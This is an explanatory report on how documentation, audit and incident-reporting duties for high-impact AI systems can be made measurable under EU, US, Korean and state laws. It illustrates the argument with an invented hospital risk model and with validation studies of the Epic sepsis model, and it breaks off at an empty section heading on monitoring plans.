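# Documentation, auditability and incident reporting as measurable duties for high-impact AI systems

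## High-impact AI systems and measurable duties

A high-impact AI system is one whose failure can seriously harm people's health, safety, rights or livelihood, or disrupt critical services. Examples include software that filters job applications and software that helps decide which hospital patient a doctor sees first. Governments in Europe, Asia and the United States now place three duties, in varying combinations, on the organisations responsible for these systems: keep a record of the system, let others check it, and report when it fails. Most of the work falls to the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Some falls to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or an employer.

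Documentation, auditability and incident-reporting duties are of little use if nobody can tell whether an organisation has met them. Some legal wordings let an inspector settle this by checking dates, but others allow two competent inspectors to reach opposite answers about the same file. A measurable duty is a legal or contractual duty with five parts: a named holder, a trigger, an observable act, a deadline, and a check on which two inspectors would agree. The law must first define which systems the duty covers, and the main regimes differ considerably on this.

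### Which systems count as high-impact

The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses the term "high-risk". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act after its July 2026 revision, sets out two routes into this category. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I laws cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The second route depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, users and conditions the provider specifies. Annex III lists purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

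A provider can treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment before release and register the system. Systems that profile individual people do not qualify for this exemption. The 2026 revision also excluded features that serve only convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

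In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds only US federal agencies. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, civil rights, access to employment or credit, or human health and safety. The memorandum, archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws as *Memo 25-21* (2025), lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. To rebut the presumption, an agency must document its reasons.

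Much then depends on the meaning of "principal basis". Human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact category. Kupor (2026), the director of the federal personnel office, told agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* to look at what actually justifies a decision. The AI output was generally not a principal basis if the file shows that an official went back to the application and reached an independent conclusion, but it was if the official merely ratified the output. An agency's records therefore partly determine whether the documentation rules apply.

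South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an AI system is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The Act lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, hiring and loans, and lets the government add more by decree. It is less clear how significant the effect must be. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticised the September 2025 draft of the decree for leaving the definition unclear and handing the decision to the ministry.

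California and New York instead use computing and revenue thresholds in their laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most computation-intensive general models. According to the National Law Review, California defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest obligations fall on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state also adopted California's revenue test, with enforcement from January 2027.

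Anyone with the accounts and the training records can apply these thresholds, unlike a standard such as "significant effect". But they are proxies for danger, and legislators can change them for reasons that have little to do with it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill's revenue threshold was raised from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition, and the same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The higher threshold took a company with $400 million in revenue out of the top tier even if its models stayed the same.

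In an invented example, a model scores 200,000 patients a year in 40 hospitals so that staff can review the most urgent cases first. Two per cent of these patients, or 4,000 a year, deteriorate. The average hospital has 5,000 scored patients a year, of whom 100 deteriorate.

In South Korea, this system would fall within the health care area. If a US federal agency ran the hospitals, the presumption would apply, because the list of fifteen includes patient risk assessment. The Californian and New York laws would not apply to a provider that had trained nothing larger than this model. In the EU, the model is high-risk through Annex I if medical device law treats it as a device and requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III separately lists emergency patient triage systems, a description that fits the model better in an emergency department than on an ordinary ward.

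### What makes a duty measurable

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system's technical documentation be "kept up-to date" but sets no deadline for updating it. Incident reporting rules in the EU and California commonly allow 15 days to report.

| Part | "Keep documentation up to date" | "Report within 15 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The provider, though Article 11 itself names nobody | The provider or frontier developer |
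| Trigger | Unstated; presumably any change that matters | Awareness of an incident that meets the legal definition |
| Observable act | A revision of unspecified extent | Delivery of a report to an authority |
| Deadline | None | 15 days |
| Check | Compare the file with the system, then judge whether the gap matters | Subtract one date from another |

Suppose the hospital provider releases a retrained model on 1 March, and on 1 April the file still describes the old one. One inspector finds a breach, while another accepts the provider's explanation that it revises the file every quarter. Article 11 allows both readings. But if a hospital tells the provider about a serious incident on 3 March and the authority receives the provider's report 17 days later, on 20 March, both inspectors will call the report late.

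The trigger for the reporting duty is also open to dispute. The EU definition of a serious incident covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health. If a patient with a falsely low score dies, and a nurse could also have noticed the decline, the provider may argue that the reporting period never started, and setting a deadline does not resolve that disagreement.

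Drafters can make vague duties more precise without making them harsher. The Act already defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. OMB's similar concept covers updates that would make earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Either could trigger a duty to update the file. A hospital contract could go further and require the provider to update the file within ten working days of releasing any new model version, with the same version number in the file and in the system's logs. An inspector would then compare the release date with the update date, and the version number in the file with the one in the logs.

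The same text often contains both measurable and unmeasurable duties. Article 11 requires the documentation to exist before the system goes on the market, which an inspector can check fairly easily. The federal memorandum gives an agency 30 days to tell OMB about any waiver from the minimum safeguards, but requires updates to impact assessments only "periodically".

A regulator can test whether two inspectors would agree by giving both the same 100 files. Suppose each passes 80 files, and they reach the same verdict on 80. Two inspectors who passed files at random at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance, is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa should be close to 1 for a check that consists of subtracting dates.

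### Duties to act and duties to achieve a result

A provider meets a reporting duty by filing the report, whatever the outcome for the people affected. Lawyers would call this a duty to act. A provider can breach a duty to achieve a result even if it does everything it promised to do, because the outcome can still fall short. Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains both kinds of duty. High-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", which is a result, and the provider must declare the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use, which is an act.

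An inspector can easily see whether the instructions contain an accuracy figure. It is harder to judge whether the figure is good enough, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Article 9 helps a little by requiring providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. An inspector can at least check that the provider set the threshold before the test and hold the provider to it.

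Even when the parties agree on a number, verifying results takes a lot of data. Suppose the contract requires the hospital model to flag at least 85% of the patients who deteriorate. Across all 40 hospitals, that means 3,400 of 4,000 patients, with a margin of sampling error (at the usual 95% level) of about one percentage point either way. In a single hospital with 100 such patients, the margin is about seven points. If the model flagged only 80 of the 100, the hospital could not conclude much, because a model that met the standard exactly would do that badly roughly one year in ten. The provider, or a regulator with data from every site, could easily detect a fall to 80% that any one hospital would struggle to detect.

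Documentation, access for auditors and incident reporting are duties to act. That makes them comparatively easy to enforce, but it also means that a provider can comply with all of them and still sell a medical model that misses patients it should flag. The case for these duties therefore depends on evidence that records, checks and reports lead people to find failures sooner and fix them in more places.

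### How the duties depend on each other

Suppose a patient in one of the 40 hospitals deteriorates overnight after receiving a low score. The investigator starts with the log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system received, did and produced. It shows the score, the model version and that a blood test value was missing. The provider's technical file shows that this value was almost always present in the data used to test the system. An auditor, who did not build the system and checks it against stated criteria, then compares the file with the logs from all 40 hospitals and finds that the value has been missing at six of them since a change of laboratory software.

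The provider should now correct the file, warn the hospitals and start tracking missing values. If it leaves the file uncorrected, the next auditor will check the system against a description that someone already knows is wrong. Without a version number in the log, the investigator could not have told which edition of the file applied.

EU law supports parts of this loop. Article 12 requires logging that helps people identify risks and monitor the system after release, and Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from that monitoring. But Article 12 prescribes the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The hospital model's log must capture "events relevant for"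 the purposes of the article. A provider that stored scores without the patient data behind them might argue that it had complied, but the investigator in the example could not have proceeded without that data.

### The EU timetable and the missing standards

None of these EU requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market still have a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements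 into the EU's machinery regulation, also with a target date of 2 August 2028.

The hospital model's deadline therefore depends on its classification. As a medical device it has until August 2028, but it would have eight months less as an emergency triage system. Its duties could also change, because a new paragraph in Article 2 allows the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

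Technical standards can help make duties measurable by replacing words such as "appropriate" with a test method, a list of fields or a number. A provider that follows a harmonised standard also gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching part of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

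The standards are late. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows an original deadline of April 2025, which the Commission later moved to August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, decided that a draft could skip the final vote if it had a positive result in public consultation. They would leave any comments from the consultation for the next version.

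The first standard in support of the Act appeared in July 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for a provider's quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control design, documentation and changes. That month, a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed the European standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, datasets, bias and cybersecurity as under development. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

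The data sheet lists a published international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, and another for the bodies that audit and certify those systems, ISO/IEC 42006. International standards on AI system logging and on the data an incident report should contain were still in preparation.

Existing standards mostly concern how an organisation runs its procedures. An inspector can use EN 18286 to establish that the hospital provider has a logging procedure, who approved it and when. It is still a matter of opinion whether the log contains enough information to explain why a patient was missed.

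## Documenting intended purpose and data lineage

The EU AI Act is more specific about technical documentation than about logs. Article 11 requires a file that demonstrates the system's compliance and gives authorities what they need to check it. The minimum contents appear in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which has nine items. In plain words, they are:

1. A general description: the intended purpose, the provider, the version and how it relates to earlier ones, the hardware and software it works with, the user interface and the instructions for use.
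2. How the provider built the system: the development steps, any pre-trained models from other companies, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the training data, the human oversight measures, changes planned in advance, cybersecurity, and test reports with dates and signatures.
3. What the system can and cannot do, including its accuracy for particular groups of people, the harm it could foreseeably cause, and the input data it needs.
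4. Why the chosen performance measures suit this system.
5. The risk management system.
6. The changes the provider has made over the system's life.
7. The harmonised standards the provider applied or, if it applied none, a detailed account of what it did instead.
8. A copy of the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act.
9. The arrangements for checking performance after release, including the monitoring plan.

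An inspector can check some items quickly, such as whether a test report is dated and signed. Item 4 requires an argument, and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether one paragraph is enough. Item 7 will be long for most providers while most of the harmonised standards are missing. The list applies only "as applicable" to the system, so a provider can leave an item out. A hospital's contract could require the provider to write "not applicable" for any item it omits and give a reason.

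Smaller firms may supply the same elements in simplified form. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, as revised in July 2026, firms that do so must use a form drawn up by the Commission, which the outside bodies that assess products before sale must accept. The revision extended this option beyond small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps". ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a trade association's guide, describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. Eligibility depends on the firm's size, not on how many people its system affects, so a provider with 60 employees could use the simplified form for a model that scores 200,000 patients a year.

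### The form for general-purpose models

Many high-impact systems are now built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company trained. The EU has separate documentation rules for these models and a voluntary code of practice that helps companies follow them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency rules.

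The code's deadlines are clearer than Article 11's. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) requires signatories to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Signatories must also answer information requests from downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems, within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. But the duty to update the documentation is again open-ended, since it covers "relevant changes" and sets no date.

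Signatories can record everything in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. They describe the model's architecture in about 20 words, its intended uses in about 200 and the training process in about 400. They also give the number of parameters, the computation and energy used, and information about the training data. The form has no field for accuracy or test results, which take up much of Annex IV. This is partly because nobody can say how accurate a model should be before deciding what it is for. Providers of the most advanced models have further documentation duties under the safety chapter.

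Tick marks on the form show who may see each field. Downstream providers can see the broad types of source, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data, and how the model's provider cleaned and processed the data. They do not automatically see how the provider obtained and selected the data, what regions and subjects it covers, or what the provider did about bias. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask for those fields, and only when they need them for a specific task. A downstream provider that knows what to ask for can request further information it needs for its own compliance.

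The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* finds gaps in the code's transparency chapter. It argues that documentation should focus on the parts of development that matter most in the real world, many of which are data practices.

### Why intended purpose comes first

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Sales materials matter because a provider has reason to describe its product more broadly to customers than to regulators.

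The hospital provider might write: "This model ranks adult patients on general wards by their risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours, so that a nurse can decide whom to review first. It is not for children, emergency triage or discharge decisions." This statement keeps the model out of the Annex III entry on emergency triage. It also determines the test data, since the European Commission's *Article 10* requires datasets that are representative in view of the intended purpose and that reflect the setting where people will use the system. Records from adult wards suit this purpose, but they could not support a claim about "all hospital patients".

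The statement also helps an auditor distinguish intended use from misuse. Suppose 5% of the 200,000 patients, or 10,000 a year, are children whom staff score anyway. Under the statement above, scoring them is misuse, but the provider still has to consider it when assessing risks because Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the statement had said only that the model "supports clinical decisions", an auditor could not tell whether the provider should have tested the model on children or the hospitals made a mistake by scoring them.

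### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Intended purpose is harder to define for a general-purpose product such as a chatbot. Suppose an employer uploads 300 CVs and asks the chatbot to pick the best 20. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but the chatbot's provider may never have mentioned it.

The European Commission's *Draft commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would base the chatbot's intended purpose on everything the provider has published about it. If the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Prohibiting use in hiring in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude it if the provider's advertising shows the chatbot sorting CVs. The guidelines are a draft and would not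 be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may be demanding for providers. The worry is reasonable, because any capable chatbot can rank CVs. But without such a rule, a provider could avoid every high-risk duty by adding one sentence to its terms of service and still sell to HR departments.

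Having a manager make the final choice does not exempt the employer either. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human decides. This test is wider than the American "principal basis" test. If the manager reads only the 20 CVs that the chatbot picked, the chatbot has in effect rejected the other 280 applicants.

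### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

The employer might use the chatbot for hiring even if its provider has excluded that use clearly and everywhere. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

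The employer would then need an Annex IV file, including details of the design choices and training data of a model it has used only through a chat window. The 2026 revision partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, inform it of known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. But this requirement does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer therefore has all of the provider's duties but no right under that paragraph to the documents it needs to meet them.

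This outcome is defensible, since a company that forbids a use should not have to do paperwork for customers who ignore the ban. It may also deter employers who know the rule. But if an employer does not know the rule, the outcome does little for applicants, because nobody then holds a complete file on the system that rejected them.

A hospital could get into the same position without anyone deciding to change how the model is used. If emergency staff start using the ward model's scores to choose whom to treat first, the model has a new purpose, but there is no contract, release or obvious date to mark the change. If the model was not high-risk before, the hospital has arguably become a provider by changing its purpose. If it was already high-risk, the question is whether using unaltered software on different patients counts as a substantial modification. The Commission is preparing separate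 guidelines on Article 25. In the meantime, a contract could require hospitals to approve each department that receives scores, which would at least give each new use a date.

General-purpose models have a more measurable test for when a company that modifies one becomes its provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. But the test doesn't measure changes in purpose, and a recruitment firm could adapt the model to rank CVs with a tiny fraction of that computation.

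### Following data from source to model

Data lineage is the traceable history of the data behind a system. Article 10 covers most of this history: where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how people labelled and cleaned the data, what the provider assumes it measures, and what is missing from it. Annex IV requires the file to describe much of this too. Neither text explicitly covers which model versions were trained on each dataset.

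A complete entry for one of the hospital provider's datasets might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question an auditor can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Records of 180,000 adult ward patients at 12 hospitals, 2021 to 2023; extracted 15 January 2024 | Do these hospitals resemble the 40 that use the model? |
| Permission | Hospitals collected the data for patient care; contracts and an ethics approval allow work on deterioration models until the end of 2028 | May the provider use the data for this purpose, and for how long? |
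| Selection | All adult stays on general wards; no maternity, emergency or intensive care patients | Whom did the provider leave out? |
| Labelling | "Deteriorated" means death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours; two nurses each checked 500 cases and agreed on 470 | Does the label match the intended purpose? |
| Cleaning | Provider removed 9,000 patients with no blood result on the first day; 171,000 remain, of whom 3,420 deteriorated | Did cleaning hide a problem that hospitals still have? |
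| Split | Eight hospitals for training (114,000 patients), two for tuning (28,500), two for testing (28,500); no patient in more than one part | Could the model have learned from its own test patients? |
| Known gaps | No hospital with fewer than 200 beds | Where might the model do worse than the file suggests? |
| Model versions | 2.0 to 2.3, each with the dataset's digital fingerprint | Which released models depend on this data? |

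The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can confirm that the data on the provider's server is the data the entry describes.

The cleaning field would have helped with the missing blood test value in the earlier example. The provider had removed nearly all patients without that value, so its tests could not show how the model handles them. An auditor could have raised this before release just by reading the entry.

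A less obvious problem in the labelling field is that the label can partly measure the supply of beds. A patient counts as deteriorated after an unplanned move to intensive care, but a hospital with no free beds may keep a very sick patient on the ward. Article 10 requires providers to formulate assumptions of this kind, and a written definition lets an auditor question it. The nurses' 94% agreement does not show that the definition is sound, because both could apply a flawed definition in the same way.

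People can also follow the chain backwards. Suppose one of the eight training hospitals discovers that its clocks were wrong, so some "early" readings were taken after the patient had collapsed. That hospital supplied about 14,250 patients, one in eight of the training set. The last field shows that versions 2.0 to 2.3 all used them, so the provider can work out whom to warn. If the provider had described the dataset carefully but not linked it to the versions, it would have to retrain them all or guess which were affected.

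### From datasheets to legal forms

These records derive from two voluntary formats. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the first in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modeled on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and which uses suit it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the second in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card briefly describes a trained model's intended use and its performance, broken down by factors such as the age or sex of the people it assesses.

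Other groups then extended the formats to cover more of a system's life. The Partnership on AI's *Current Recommendations on Documentation for Transparency in the ML Lifecycle* (2021) covered datasets and models in one scheme, with sections on integrating a model into a product and maintaining it afterwards. The Open Data Institute's *AI Data Transparency* (2024) also lists data cards and system cards, which describe a whole AI system. It found that developers' use of all these formats often remained ad hoc.

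EU law has mostly incorporated the datasheet and model card formats. Annex IV of the AI Act calls for training data to be described "in terms of datasheets", and the form for general-purpose models covers much of what a model card does, except evaluation results. The main change is that once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that omits an applicable Annex IV item will be in breach of the Act, whereas an awkward heading can be skipped in a voluntary model card.

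### What an audit of dataset licences found

A licence is the usual record of permission to use a public dataset. To check how reliable these records are, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models back to their creators. The group then compared the creators' licences with those displayed on the sites where developers find data.

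*Data Provenance*, a secondhand summary of the audit, reports that 72% of datasets on GitHub, 70% on Papers with Code and 69% on Hugging Face had no stated licence. The manual search reduced the share to 30%, so roughly 40% of the datasets had a licence that the platform had failed to record. Many of the licences shown were also wrong. The summary puts the mismatch rate on Hugging Face at 66%, and in 27% of cases the platform's version was more permissive than the creator's, so a developer who relied on it could break the real terms.

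The fall from about 70% to 30% suggests that much missing lineage can be recovered with effort. But the audit covered only deliberately assembled datasets, whose lineage is easier to trace. A dataset's licence also does not prove that its compiler had the right to the texts in it.

The group's 2024 follow-up, *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training collections. Within about a year, site owners had restricted roughly 5% of the text in one of these collections, C4, through robots.txt, the file that lists what automated crawlers may fetch. Among C4's most actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. A permission entry for web data therefore needs a date, because site owners may later restrict pages that were open to crawlers.

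### The objection from web-scale data

Developers of large language models can object that nobody could write entries like the hospital's for their training data. The general-purpose form gives 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, or word fragments, as an example dataset size. At 1,000 tokens a page, that is 15 billion pages, which would take one person about 139,000 working years at one minute a page.

This is a good argument against having people review each page, but documenting lineage does not require that. A crawler can automatically record the address, the date and the site's robots.txt file, and the developer's software can record which filters each page passed. A full record of sources for web data therefore mostly requires storage and effort, but a full record of permissions is probably impossible because software cannot establish who owns every photograph, quotation and comment on a page.

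The EU partly addresses data lineage by requiring every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that release models under open-source licences, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training. Providers must list large public datasets by name, identify their crawlers and the period of collection, and describe any user data and synthetic data. For scraped text, they must list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, while smaller firms list the top 5% or the top 1,000.

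A provider that scraped 10 million domains would list one million of them. Those would probably account for most of the text, since large sites supply far more than small ones. The owners of the other nine million would not find their domains on the list. The Commission recommends that providers answer these owners on request, but this is voluntary. A smaller firm that scraped the same number of domains but listed only 1,000 would disclose 0.01% of them.

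The template also protects trade secrets in other ways. Providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, they report the amount of data only in three very broad ranges, and they can leave third parties' private datasets unnamed unless their use is already public. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

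The duty to publish a summary of training content took effect in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 and a deadline of August 2027 for models already on the market. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

The limits of the summary would matter to the hospital provider if it added a general-purpose language model to read nurses' notes. The provider would still have the full history of its own 171,000 records. But if it tested the new system on a public collection of medical notes, an auditor would want to know whether the language model had been trained on those notes, because that would inflate the results. If the summary named the collection, the auditor would know that it had. If the notes had come in through a web crawl, a list of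 domains could show only that the model might have been trained on them.

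## Documenting validation results and monitoring plans

Validation means testing whether a system performs well enough for its intended purpose on data not used to build it. Data lineage lets an auditor confirm that the test data were separate. The validation record must describe the test in enough detail for buyers to judge whether the result would hold in their own setting.

Suppose one of the 40 hospitals runs the model for a year without showing staff the scores, then compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Its record might look like this:

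| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test population | 5,000 adult ward patients at one hospital in 2025, of whom 100 deteriorated |
| Differences from the training data | The hospital has 150 beds, and every training hospital had at least 200; 12% of patients had no blood result, and the provider had removed such patients from its data |
| Outcome | Death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours |
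| Metric and reason | Share of deteriorating patients whom the model flagged beforehand, because the hospital bought it to avoid missing them |
| Decision threshold | A score of 60 out of 100, which produces about one flag a day; nurses can handle that many |
| Result | The model flagged 80 of the 100, and 320 of the other 4,900 |
| Uncertainty | 80%, with a 95% interval of 72% to 88% |
| Subgroups | Patients under 40: 8 of 10 flagged, too few to judge |
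| Known failures | The model missed 7 of the 12 deteriorating patients who had no blood result |
| Who ran the test | The hospital's own analysts, without the provider |

The result is hard to interpret without the threshold. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 40, the model would find more of the 100 patients but also raise more false alarms. At 60, the model raises 400 flags, of which 80 are correct, so nurses review five patients for each one who would deteriorate.

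Developers often report a different metric, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing models before anyone has picked a threshold, but a hospital cannot use it to calculate how many patients the model will miss or how many false alarms nurses will get.

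### How much a test of 5,000 patients can show

The uncertainty in the 80% depends on the 100 patients who deteriorated, not on the full 5,000. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the number of deteriorating patients. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 8 percentage points either way, so the test can't rule out the 85% in the provider's contract.

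For the ten patients under 40, the margin is about 25 points. This would put the upper end of the interval at 105%, because the formula breaks down with so few patients. An exact method gives 44% to 97%. The model might find nearly all young patients who deteriorate or miss more than half of them, so the record is not enough to show that it works for this age group.

To get the margin for this group down to 8 points, the hospital would need about 100 young patients who deteriorate. At ten a year, that would take a decade. All 40 hospitals together would have enough in three months if their patients are similar, so the provider has good reason to pool subgroup results.

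Very large studies have the same problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 visits to nine US hospitals. Their results for 1,397 obstetric admissions are based on a single case of sepsis. The AUC for this group was 0.04 (interval 0.03 to 0.05) under one definition of sepsis and 0.80 (interval 0.78 to 0.81) under another. Both intervals look precise because the researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the data, which cannot show how much a second case might differ from the first. A record should therefore give the number of cases in every subgroup as well as the interval.

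### The Epic sepsis model

The model in that study is the second version of one made by Epic Systems, a major US supplier of hospital record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked that version against the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019.

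Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's threshold score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight to find one case.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by recognising patients doctors are already treating. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking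 in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later measured how much the timing mattered at the same hospital, calculating the AUC for 77,582 stays in three ways. The AUC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge counted and 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis counted. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when scores from after clinicians had begun to test for or treat sepsis were also excluded. Some of the fall is natural, since less information is available early in a stay. But a hospital buys such a model to catch cases that its doctors have not noticed yet, so 0.47 is the relevant figure.

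A buyer who saw only an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 could not have anticipated any of this. The most useful warning would have been an entry for the outcome, stating that Epic identified cases from billing codes and timed them by clinicians' actions. A doctor could have seen the problem at once. The list of inputs would also have helped, because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise in response to treatment. An entry for who ran the test would have shown that the figures came from the developer. The number of patients found at the recommended threshold would probably have helped less, since Epic would have calculated it with the same flawed definition of the outcome.

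Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it performed better than the old version at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

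The second version still needs a local validation record, because the threshold required to find 60% of sepsis cases differs between health systems. One would have needed a threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37. A hospital that copied the threshold of 37 could miss far more patients than it expected, even if the software worked as designed.

Missing blood tests are also a problem here. Epic advised against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, and the researchers excluded them. If those cases count as missed, the model found about 42% of sepsis cases there instead of 60%. Counting them as missed is harsh, because hardly any tool could give early warning of sepsis that begins within an hour. But a hospital that expects the model to cover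 its emergency department needs to know both figures.

The choice of test population can also make a model look better than it is. Dutta and colleagues found an overall AUC of 0.89 under the consensus definition, but about two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department and rarely had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A hospital that wants to use the model on its wards should look for the AUC among admitted patients.

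### What a monitoring plan contains

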